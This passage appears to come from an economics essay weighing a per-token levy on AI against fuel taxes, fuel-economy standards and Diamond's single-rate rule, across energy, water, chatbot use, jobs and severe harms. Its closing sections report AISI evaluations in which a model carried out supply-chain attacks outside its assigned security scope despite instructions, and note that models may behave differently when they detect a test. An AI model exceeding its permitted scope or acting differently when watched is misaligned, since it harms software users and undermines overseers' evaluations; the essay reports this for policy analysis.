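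They then simulated a fuel tax of 50 cents a litre in Germany in 2011. A product tax that raised the same revenue came to €699 for each litre that a car needed per 100 kilometres. Under the product tax, a driver who chooses a car that uses one litre less per 100 kilometres saves €699, however much they drive. Under the fuel tax, the same choice saves someone who drives 10,000 kilometres a year €50 a year, worth about €490 over the car's life. Someone who drives 25,000 kilometres saves €125 a year, worth about €1,210. The fuel tax therefore gives a stronger incentive to the driver who would save more fuel.

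With full foresight, total fuel use fell by 18.1% under the fuel tax and 12.0% under the product tax. Grigolon and colleagues held each person's mileage fixed, so the difference didn't come from people driving less. The product tax raised the average fuel economy of the cars sold by more, but more of that improvement went to people who drove little. The fuel tax also did better at the estimated foresight of 0.91.

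The order reversed when γ was 0.5, with fuel use falling by 12.0% under the fuel tax and 15.2% under the product tax. If the two drivers count only half of their future savings, the fuel tax gives them incentives of about €240 and €610 to choose the efficient car. Both are smaller than the €699 incentive on the price tag, so the product tax influences their choice more.

The fuel tax was also cheaper for a given reduction in harm. In one simulation, the economists assumed that the harm from each litre rose by 20 cents, and compared a fuel tax with a product tax that reduced total harm equally. Before counting the tax revenue, buyers lost €3.4 billion under the fuel tax and €5.3 billion under the product tax. After counting everything, society gained €186 million from the fuel tax and €112 million from the product tax.

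The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The mileage figures came from a British survey, and the economists assumed that people in the other six countries drove similar distances. The gap between the taxes narrowed when the economists allowed for differences in how much buyers cared about fuel costs for reasons other than mileage. They also didn't follow the used-car market, so some of the fuel counted as saved may have been burned in older cars.

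The foresight condition could be a problem for AI, because customers may find it hard to predict their use. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in a share prospectus amended in November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. On average, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A business that ran 10 million tokens a month when it chose its set-up could now be running 90 million, well past the invented break-even of 50 million. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant said that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. This account is second-hand and concerns only one client, so it is weak evidence about other customers.

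But a company can correct this mistake faster than a car buyer can, because it gets its AI bill every month and can often change its set-up without waiting 15 years. Very heavy customers also don't need much foresight. In the worked example, the heavy customer saves $900 by spending $50, so it would have to overlook more than 94% of the saving to make the wrong choice. Short-sightedness matters more for customers just above the break-even. Switching does less good for each of them, but the losses could add up if there were many.

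### What fuel-economy rules miss

A fuel-economy standard works much like a product tax, since it makes inefficient cars relatively more expensive however far people drive them. But two models with the same fuel economy do very different amounts of damage if people usually drive one twice as far before scrapping it. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, estimated how much is lost by ignoring these differences in how long models last.

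The method uses R-squared, a common measure of how well one variable predicts another. It runs from 0, which is no better than always guessing the average, to 1, which is perfect prediction. An invented example with four car models shows why R-squared can also measure the success of a tax. The less efficient models use twice as much fuel per kilometre as the efficient ones, and the long-lived models travel three times as far as the short-lived ones.

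| Model | Lifetime harm | Error if every car pays $6,000 | Error if the tax depends on fuel economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, short-lived | $2,000 | $4,000 too high | $2,000 too high |
| Efficient, long-lived | $6,000 | None | $2,000 too low |
| Thirsty, short-lived | $4,000 | $2,000 too high | $4,000 too high |
| Thirsty, long-lived | $12,000 | $6,000 too low | $4,000 too low |

The ideal tax on each car equals the harm it causes over its lifetime. A government that can observe only fuel economy does best by taxing each car at the average lifetime harm for its group, which is $4,000 for efficient cars and $8,000 for inefficient ones.

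The loss from a wrong tax grows with the square of the error. If the error doubles, about twice as many people make the wrong purchase, and the average loss on each wrong purchase also doubles. With errors measured in thousands of dollars, the squared errors add up to 16 + 0 + 4 + 36 = 56 when every car pays the same tax, and to 4 + 4 + 16 + 16 = 40 when the tax depends on fuel economy. The fuel-economy tax therefore removes 16 of the 56, or about 29% of the loss. That fraction is the R-squared, because a regression line minimizes the sum of squared errors.

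For real cars, Jacobsen and colleagues got almost the same figure. In the 2018 version of the paper, they combined odometer readings from California's emissions tests with national records of when cars left the road. They calculated each model's average lifetime mileage and regressed its lifetime fuel use on its fuel-economy rating. For models from 1988 to 1992 with at least 200 scrapped cars on record, R-squared was 0.29. Other ways of grouping and weighting the data gave results between 0.17 and 0.34. They conclude that fuel-economy policy recovers about a quarter to a third of the gain available from a policy that also accounts for lifetime mileage.

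That gain is relative to a uniform tax on all cars, set at the average harm. The figure therefore measures how well a policy distinguishes between cars, and excludes the benefit of making cars in general more expensive.

Reading R-squared as a share of the gain also requires some assumptions. The harm from each model must stay fixed when the tax changes, and demand must be linear in prices over the relevant range. The errors in the tax must be unrelated to how strongly buyers respond to prices, and close substitutes must not tend to have similar errors. If they do, people rarely switch between an overtaxed model and an undertaxed one, and the standard performs better than R-squared suggests. If models with similar fuel economy are close substitutes, the standard performs worse. Jacobsen and colleagues allowed for both patterns and found that the results changed little.

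The 0.29 figure probably overstates how well the standard performs compared with a fuel tax. A fuel tax would also encourage people to drive less and to scrap inefficient cars sooner, and the calculation doesn't include either response.

A policy can ignore something and still have a high R-squared. The same economists found that a policy based on an old, inaccurate American fuel-economy test would still achieve more than 95% of the possible gain. The test's errors were small compared with the real differences between cars, whereas the differences in lifetime mileage were large.

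The comparable AI policy would be a fixed charge on each model, set by its performance in safety tests. A model with a billion users would face the same charge as one with a thousand if they got the same score. This could still work well if models differed greatly in harm per token but little in how much people ran them. The spread in this car study is between car models, so it isn't direct evidence about heavy and light customers of the same AI model. Grigolon and colleagues' study of drivers is more relevant to that comparison.

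### How unevenly people use AI

Usage varies less among drivers than among AI customers. In the British survey, half of people drove less than 10,200 kilometres a year, and one in ten drove more than 25,000, about two and a half times the median. Even that modest variation was enough to favour the fuel tax.

For AI, the best public figures are about revenue. By September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. More than 1,900 of them had reached $1 million, and about 250 had reached $10 million. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of the $33.24 billion in revenue from the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. That average is more than 16,000 times the $100,000 annual threshold, whereas the heavy customer in the worked example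 runs only 900 times as much as a light one.

Anthropic's revenue has become somewhat less concentrated among its largest customers. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* notes that two customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025, while no customer provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that customers outside the top five generated 79% of revenue in the third quarter. The top five therefore generated 21% of the quarter's $16.96 billion, an average of about $700 million each.

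These figures exaggerate the case for a levy. Anthropic doesn't name its largest customers, but a customer of that size could well be a company that builds Claude into a product for millions of its own users. If the company can install a safeguard in the product once, it is in the same position as a developer, and how unevenly its users behave doesn't affect whether a levy is the better choice. If each user has to protect its own computers, that unevenness does matter, but Anthropic's revenue from the company doesn't measure it.

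Revenue is also only a rough guide to tokens. Customers who negotiate discounts run more tokens per dollar, and customers who choose expensive models run fewer. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, but a subscriber's payment shows almost nothing about how much they use. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers and said fewer than 5% would reach them at current usage. It also said one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model.

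The study of OpenRouter's traffic by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late that year. Programming requests often contained more than 20,000 tokens of input, compared with an average of about 6,000 for all requests. This suggests that customers who use AI to write software use far more tokens than those who ask it occasional questions. But the study groups tokens mainly by model, task and region, so it doesn't show how much of the total comes from the heaviest customers.

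Heavy customers may also do more or less harm per token than light ones. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. These customers probably include rival companies training their own models on Claude's answers.

No large AI company appears to publish how many tokens each customer uses, how many of those tokens come from agents, or what it costs a typical business to run an agent safely. Without the last figure, nobody can calculate the break-even, the usage above which safer operation prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose safer operation prevents $1 of harm per million tokens and costs a business $5,000 a month. The break-even is then 5 billion tokens a month, or $240,000 a year at $4 per million tokens. Some of Anthropic's 11,900 larger customers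 would be above that and others below, so a levy that varied with the set-up would do better than a rule covering all of them. If safer operation cost only $50 a month, nearly all of them would be far above the break-even, and a rule for every customer spending more than $100,000 a year would do about as well as the levy.

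## When tokens and compute are poor measures of harm

In the last example, heavy and light customers who used the same set-up did the same harm per million tokens, but harm per token often depends on what the tokens are used for. One customer may use a million tokens to summarise contracts and another to write fraudulent emails, and a levy per million tokens charges both the same. Any single rate will be too high for some uses and too low for others, so the government has to look for the least bad one.

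### Choosing a single rate

Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out what that rate is. It is an average of the harm per unit in each use, with more weight on the uses that respond more to price:

best levy = (s₁ × h₁ + s₂ × h₂ + … + sₙ × hₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here h is the harm that one more unit of a use does to others, and s is the number of units by which that use falls when its price rises by $1.

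To see why, suppose the levy is already t per unit and the government raises it by a cent. Each use shrinks in proportion to its s. Every unit given up prevents h of harm, but the customer loses t of value, because the unit was worth that much more to them than its pre-tax price. Raising the levy makes sense until the total value lost equals the total harm prevented. That happens when t times the sum of the s terms equals the sum of the s × h terms, which is Diamond's rule.

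Suppose summaries do $1 of harm per million tokens and spam does $9. If each $1 added to the price reduces both uses by 5 million tokens, the best levy is $5 per million tokens. If it reduces summaries by 9 million and spam by only 1 million, the best levy drops to $1.80, because a higher rate would mostly cut summaries. If it reduces spam by 9 million and summaries by 1 million, the best levy rises to $8.20.

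A levy on tokens would probably deter very little profitable crime. A fraudulent email of 200 tokens costs 0.4 cents to write at $20 per million tokens, and a levy of $2 per million tokens would add 0.04 cents. A criminal who takes $500 from one victim in every 5,000 emails earns an average of 10 cents an email, so the levy would barely reduce the profit.

Diamond wrote about congested facilities, and his rule changes if people respond to crowding as well as to price. When an AI company is short of servers, a levy that drives away people writing summaries also makes the service faster for spammers. If they send more spam as a result, the best levy is lower.

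### How much a single rate can achieve

Suppose each $1 increase in price reduces every type of use by s units. Without a levy, a use that causes $h of harm per unit is s × h units too high. Society's loss on these excess units ranges from almost nothing for the most valuable, which is worth almost $h more than its price, to $h for the least valuable, which is worth only its price. The loss averages $h/2 per excess unit, for a total of s × h²/2. A levy of $t per unit leaves a loss of s × (h − t)²/2, whether t is below or above h.

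When all uses respond alike, the best levy equals the mean harm. The loss that remains is then proportional to the variance of h, while the loss without a levy was proportional to the mean of h². The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so

share of the gain captured = (mean of h)² / (mean of h²) = 1 / (1 + CV²)

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of harm per unit divided by its mean. The "gain" is what a government could achieve by charging every use exactly the harm it does. (The R-squared that Jacobsen and colleagues used for cars starts from a uniform tax, whereas this share starts from no tax.)

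If three equally common uses cause harm of $0.80, $1.00 and $1.20 per unit, the mean is $1 and a single levy captures about 97% of the gain. If one use in a hundred causes $100 of harm per unit and the rest cause none, the mean is still $1, but the levy captures only 1% of the gain.

The levy is $1 in both cases. If each of the 100 uses falls by one unit per dollar of levy, the levy is worth $50 in both. A separate rate for each use would be worth about $51 in the first case and $5,000 in the second. A low share therefore doesn't make a levy worthless, but singling out the one bad use would be worth far more.

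The share is easier to calculate for harms like the $100 one. If a fraction f of all use does equal harm and the rest does none, the share is f. Fraud probably follows this pattern, since most emails are honest. Some harms to people's rights probably do too. Faivre and Cen suggest that privacy loss and discrimination may be poor candidates for any tax. A tax on tokens would be especially unsuitable, because a model can unfairly reject a job applicant in a few hundred tokens.

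### Petrol as a measure of smog

Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, measured this problem for petrol taxes and local air pollution in California. Two cars that burn the same amount of petrol can emit very different amounts of smog-forming gases, but their drivers pay the same tax. The best uniform petrol tax removed less than a third of the welfare loss from this pollution.

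An earlier version, *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2013), describes the data and method in detail. In much of California, cars more than a few years old have to pass an emissions test every two years, and the tester also records the odometer reading. The economists used these readings to calculate how far each car travelled between tests. Petrol prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2008, so they could compare the same car's mileage at low and high prices. They then put a price on the emissions, using estimates of the damage that pollution does in each county.

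The dirtiest quarter of cars emitted about ten times as much nitrogen oxide per mile as the cleanest quarter. When the fuel cost of a mile rose by 10%, drivers of the dirtiest cars drove about 2.9% less, while drivers of the cleanest cars didn't cut back at all. Some households with two cars seem to have shifted their driving to the more efficient one. Because their drivers responded more to price, the dirty cars count for more under Diamond's rule. This raised the best tax for 1998 from 61 cents a gallon, the simple average of the harm, to 86 cents.

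This adjustment helped little. In the 2013 version, a tax equal to the simple average left 73% of the loss in place, and the best uniform tax left 70%. A small number of very dirty cars raised the average, so even the lower of the two taxes overcharged more than 72% of vehicles.

In their online appendix, Knittel and Sandler derive a formula for the share captured when harm per gallon follows a log-normal distribution, a skewed shape in which a few values are far above the rest. The share is e^(−σ²), where σ² is the variance of the logarithm of harm per gallon. In the 2013 data, σ² was about 1.47, so the formula gives 23%, which is similar to the simulation's 30%.

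Fullerton and West were more optimistic, estimating that a petrol tax alone could achieve 62% of the ideal gain. But they matched cars in a household survey to emissions data for similar cars, while Knittel and Sandler had test results for individual vehicles and found wide differences even among Toyota Corollas of the same year.

Taxing different groups of cars at different rates can recover much of what a uniform tax misses, if the groups are well chosen. Separate rates for each county reduced the remaining loss only from 70% to 65%, but separate rates for each age of car reduced it to 34%, because old cars tend to be much dirtier. Removing the dirtiest cars also helps, because the remaining cars differ less. With the dirtiest 1% scrapped, a uniform tax removed 38% of the loss instead of 30%.

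Petrol is a much better measure of climate damage, since every gallon releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide. When Knittel and Sandler added $1 of harm per gallon for every car, a uniform tax removed about 80% of the combined loss. How well a levy on AI works should likewise depend on which harm it is meant to reduce.

### Electricity, carbon and water

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy that AI systems use to do one task. Most come from models of server behavior, and only 22 come from direct measurement. The table's last column applies the earlier estimate of about 7 cents of climate damage per kilowatt-hour of average American electricity.

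| Task | Central estimate | Range | Climate damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 0.002 cents |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh | 0.02 cents |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 0.03 cents |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | 0.9 cents |
| One task for an AI agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 1 cent |

The evidence is best for chat. Estimates for a short answer vary a hundredfold across all models, but five independent estimates for typical commercial systems agree within a factor of 1.8. The figure for an agent's task comes from one analyst, Zeke Hausfather, who based it on records of his own use.

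A token levy partly reflects differences in energy use between tasks, because an agent uses many more tokens than a chat does. But energy per token also varies. Bahi cites estimates by the analyst Simon Couch of 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens that a model writes, 390 per million that it reads for the first time, and 39 per million that it rereads from storage. Agents reread a great deal because each step usually involves going back over what came before.

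On Couch's figures, a million chat tokens use 1,170 watt-hours if half are new input and half are output. A million agent tokens use only about 105 watt-hours if 90% are stored text, 8% are new input and 2% are output. A flat token levy would therefore charge the agent's owner 11 times as much per kilowatt-hour as the person chatting. If chats and agents each accounted for half of all tokens and their users responded alike to price, the levy would capture about 59% of the possible gain.

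A government could easily solve part of this problem by counting and pricing the three kinds of token separately, as providers already do. Setting the rates would be harder. No provider publishes how much energy it uses to reread stored text, and Hausfather allows for anything from 1% to 25% of the energy used for new input. On Couch's figures, the climate damage would be about 14 cents per million tokens of output and 0.3 cents per million reread. A flat charge of 50 cents per million, the upper limit of Cuban's proposal, would therefore be too high for both unless the harm from strain on the grid were large enough to cover the difference.

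Emissions per token also depend on hardware. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running a large language model on $60 chips, reports between about 22 and 436 grams of carbon dioxide per million tokens across different set-ups. A flat levy on tokens gives a company no reason to choose a cleaner set-up.

Estimates of the energy used by a prompt depend heavily on what a study counts. Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini prompt. The AI chips used only 0.14 of that, and ordinary processors and memory, idle machines and cooling used the rest. A narrower method, which counted only the chips in the most efficient data centres, gave 0.10. Even the 0.24 figure would be a poor basis for a levy, because it is a median and a small number of prompts use far more energy. Total energy use depends on the mean, which the study doesn't give.

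The carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour depends on where the data centre is. According to Ember, an energy research group, generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2024 released roughly 45 grams of carbon dioxide in France and roughly 700 in India. Google's own data centres averaged 345 grams that year, or 94 after subtracting the clean electricity the company buys. The estimated emissions from powering a prompt therefore differ almost fourfold depending on which Google figure is used. The lower figure is right if the purchases cause somebody to build clean power stations that wouldn't otherwise exist, but misleading if they only change who gets to claim the electricity.

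The time of day also matters because a grid with a lot of solar power is usually cleaner at noon than after sunset. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI (2025)* points out that companies can schedule training for cleaner hours but have to answer users in real time. A rate that varied by the hour would therefore affect jobs that can wait, such as sorting a company's archive, more than chat.

For water, it is uncertain even where the evaporation happens. Elsworth and colleagues attribute 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, to Google's median prompt, counting only the water that cools the data centre. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking (2026)* assumes a sealed cooling system that uses no water on site, but counts 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour for generating the electricity. Including electricity generation at that rate would raise the total for Google's prompt to about 0.57 millilitres. Mistral, a French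 AI company, used a broader life-cycle method and reported 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer from one of its models.

Using a litre of water also does more harm in a desert than beside a large river. Cooling by evaporating water often uses less electricity, so a levy on electricity alone could encourage a data centre in a dry region to use more water. A water charge that rose with local scarcity would avoid this. Faivre and Cen note that a water tax might also lead companies to use recycled water instead of drinking water, which a token levy would give them no reason to do.

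For all three harms, then, a local charge on the electricity or water itself would be better than a charge on tokens.

### Long conversations with chatbots

The harm from talking to a chatbot for hours falls mainly on the user, so it isn't an external harm in the usual sense. Governments would have to justify a corrective tax the way they justify cigarette taxes, by arguing that people consume more than they themselves would like to. They would also need evidence that additional use does damage.

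*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. People who used it more reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on the chatbot and less time with other people.

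But participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have talked for longer, and the trial can't separate the two. Only its comparisons between kinds of voice and conversation are causal. Personal conversations, for example, made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was good or bad for people.

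*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) randomly varied how relationship-seeking a model's behavior was, in trials with about 3,500 people. Over four weeks, people became more attached to the relationship-seeking models but enjoyed them less. A month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological health.

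These results are better evidence about design than about the amount of use, because the experimenters varied how the chatbot behaved. To find out whether heavy use is harmful, researchers would have to limit how long some randomly chosen people use the chatbot and set no limit for the others.

Even if some heavy use proves harmful, most tokens probably have nothing to do with the harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. It warned that such cases are hard to detect, and attachment isn't always harmful. If those messages caused all the harm, and each caused the same amount, a charge on every message would capture only 0.03% of the possible gain. The charge would make things worse for lonely people who benefit from a short conversation.

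### Lost jobs

A token levy meant to slow job losses will work only if token use is related to job losses. For any single task, the connection looks weak. Suppose a company uses a model to translate a 1,500-word document instead of paying a translator $150. The model processes about 2,000 input tokens and produces about 2,000 output tokens, which together cost about 5 cents at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

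If a model does a job for 5 cents that a person would do for $150, a 10% levy adds half a cent, which is too little to influence the choice between them. Adding even $15 to the price of that job, which uses 4,000 tokens, would require a levy of $3,750 per million tokens. At that rate, a programmer whose agent used a million tokens to look for a bug would owe $3,750, though the agent might not have replaced anybody.

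Displacement per token can therefore vary widely. In one case, someone lost a day's income to 2,000 tokens of output, while in the other, a million tokens helped someone do a job they still have.

The limited evidence on AI and employment concerns how people use AI, not how many tokens they use. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, but not where people mostly used it to help with their own work. This is a correlation, and other changes in those occupations may explain part of it. If it does reflect AI, employment could fall much more in one occupation than in another that uses the same number of tokens.

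A token tax wouldn't be a good way to prevent any particular layoff, even if, as Casar expects, total token use and total job losses rise together as AI spreads through the economy.

Artists and writers can also lose work to models trained on their books and pictures. A levy on tokens sold would charge the same rate for a novel in a living author's style as for a tax form, so it would do little to protect the author. A government could, however, give some of the money to authors.

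### When the unit itself changes

A levy that matches the harm when a legislature passes it may soon stop matching, partly because developers can change how their models split text into tokens. When OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer in 2024, its sample sentence in Gujarati went from 145 tokens to 33, while the English version went from 27 to 24. At a fixed rate per token, the levy on the same sentence would have fallen by 77% in Gujarati and 11% in English.

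Petrov and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. A measure of harm based on tokens would therefore count the same text differently depending on its language. That difference is partly justified if the harm is electricity use, because a model does more computation to process more tokens, but it isn't justified at all if the harm is fraud.

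Hidden reasoning has a similar effect. If a model produces 6,000 tokens of reasoning that the user never sees and then writes a 300-token answer, the levy on output is 21 times what it would be if the model had answered directly. That is roughly fair as a charge for electricity, since on Bahi's figures a reasoning answer uses about 14 times as much as a short chat answer. But a fraudulent email does the same damage however long the model spent on it. Some of the hidden tokens may also be useful for safety, because OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consider its safety rules before answering, and the levy would charge for those tokens too.

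The computation and energy behind a prompt can also fall quickly. Elsworth and colleagues attribute the 33-fold drop in energy for Google's median prompt over the year from May 2024 to a 23-fold gain from better models and a 1.4-fold gain from keeping machines busier. A charge per prompt that matched the climate damage at the start of that year would have been at least 33 times too high by the end.

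Charging for FLOP instead would solve only part of the problem. Google now does some of its calculations with numbers stored in fewer bits, which reduces the energy per operation but not the number of operations. It also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them together. This lets Google serve more answers with fewer chips. But it can increase the number of operations, because the larger model rejects some of the drafted tokens, so a levy on FLOP could discourage its use.

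A rate per kilowatt-hour would need updating less often. Average emissions per kilowatt-hour at Google's data centres, before subtracting clean-energy purchases, fell by about 6%, from 366 grams in 2023 to 345 in 2024.

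## Severe harms that few runs can cause

A levy can charge the same for every kilowatt-hour from a power station because each does about the same damage to the climate, whereas the harm from two requests to the same AI model may differ by billions of dollars if one of them helps somebody make a dangerous virus or break into a hospital's computers. For some of these harms, a small amount of help may be enough, so the number of tokens hardly matters. The number does matter for others, because a model can do more the longer it works on one task, but a levy is still a poor way to deal with them.

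### When a little help is enough

A chatbot might give a beginner the laboratory skills to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model how a biologist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

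Four people with the models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

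The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, so the trial doesn't show whether a beginner could do the whole job. Newer models may help more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would incur a levy of 70 cents at 50 cents per million. Participants who used the models more were not detectably more likely to succeed at growing cells, the one task on which the researchers made this comparison. The extra tokens may still have helped, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. But if a later model did give beginners decisive help, the levy on even a hundred times as many tokens would be only $70.

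### Spending more tokens on one task

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for how far extra computation at run time can make up for less training. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra computation per task

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is given 10,000 times the usual computation on a task, it performs that task as if it had been trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP. The extra computation is four orders of magnitude, each equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, which gives 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8. The model's actual training compute is below the thresholds in the EU and the American states, but on that task it performs like a model above all of them.

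A legislature could count the computation used to run a model toward the threshold, but then the same model might be covered when one customer runs it and exempt when another does. Ord objects that the present thresholds are meant to identify "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and the new one would have to identify both.

Ord also notes that many current techniques reach a plateau that no amount of extra computation can get past, though AI companies are quickly finding better ones. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared benchmark scores with the tokens that models used, and found that gains levelled off in models from every period. Saving a factor of ten in training took about 25 times as many tokens, which is almost exactly Ord's exchange rate. (The token counts given for one science test, 1.6 million against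 111,300, work out to only 14 times.)

Ord's example probably extends the rule too far, though small gaps in training compute are easy to close. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, a model trained with half the compute of the American threshold would need about 2.6 times as many tokens to match one trained at the threshold.

Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, as it can in computer security. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that success on simulated hacking tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. By contrast, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on a set of medical questions.

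Some long tasks seem to require a minimum number of tokens. One AISI simulation is an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first model to complete the attack, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress near that limit.

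AISI then built a better-defended network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. In the median run, GPT-6.2 Astra worked for 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, which cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

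These attacks were easier than most real ones would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models more access than AISI intended. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a human helper could improve the models' results.

### What a levy would charge an attacker

At 50 cents per million tokens, the upper limit of Cuban's proposal, the tax on an attempt that used AISI's full budget of 100 million tokens would be $50. The tax on the median run against Zero Energy would be about $37. The American frontier laws count property damage above $1 billion as a catastrophe, and raising that much would take 20 million attempts taxed at $50 each.

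The government could instead base the rate on average harm. Suppose that one in every million jobs of 100 million tokens does $1 billion of damage. The average harm is then $1,000 per job, or $10 per million tokens, on top of a price of perhaps $4. Under Diamond's rule, $10 is the best single rate only if attackers respond to price as strongly as everybody else. If they respond a hundredth as strongly, the best rate falls to about 10 cents per million tokens.

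The rate would have to be far higher to deter attackers. A criminal who expects to steal $100,000 with one attempt that uses 100 million tokens will go ahead unless the levy approaches $1,000 per million tokens. The table applies three rates to that attempt, to the heaviest user in the biology trial, and to the translator and the software firm from the earlier example.

| Levy per million tokens | Heaviest user in the biology trial, total | One attempt of 100 million tokens | Translator, per month | Software firm, per month |
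|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $0.70 | $50 | $5 | $45 |
| $10 | $14 | $1,000 | $100 | $900 |
| $1,000 | $1,400 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

At $1,000 per million tokens, the translator would give up AI long before a well-funded attacker did. A hostile government that wanted to do damage rather than make money might still pay. Google, which was processing 480 trillion tokens a month in mid-2025, would have owed $480 billion a month.

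A levy that led attackers to use fewer tokens would also reduce their success rate by less than the fall in tokens suggests. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 percentage points. An attacker who cut back from 50 million tokens to 25 million would still succeed about 25% of the time.

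High running costs alone could stop some attackers. Ord points out that someone who steals a model's weights still has to pay for the computation to run it, which could be very expensive if the model is dangerous only when it runs for a long time. A levy would add to that cost, at least for attackers who rent computing from a company that pays it. But Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one group of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year, although the estimates vary widely. If the cost of an attack fell that fast, one that costs $1 million today would cost about $14,000 in a year and less than $200 in two.

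### The same tokens on a different model

Some of the harm may come from models doing things their users never asked for. In a simulation, AISI gave models a security job with a limited scope and counted how often they went outside it and carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

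A flat levy would be the same for equally long runs of Astra and Sol, even though Astra was 4.6 times as likely to carry out an attack. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes Astra as significantly more token-efficient than Sol at security work, so Astra may do more damage with fewer tokens, and the levy for the same job might even be lower.

The government could set a different rate for each model. If Sol's rate were 50 cents per million tokens and Astra's were 4.6 times as high, or about $2.30, the charge for a run of 100 million tokens would be $230 on Astra instead of $50 on Sol. The higher rate wouldn't stop a criminal, but it might lead an ordinary business to choose Sol, since the business doesn't want the attack either.

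The models' ranking depends on the test. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. On that evidence, Astra should pay the lower rate. AISI ran its test with the filters meant to block cyberattacks switched off, and it warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI was evaluating its own product and acknowledges a similar problem with its tests. Officials would probably need separate rates for different kinds of work, and they don't yet have the measurements to set them.

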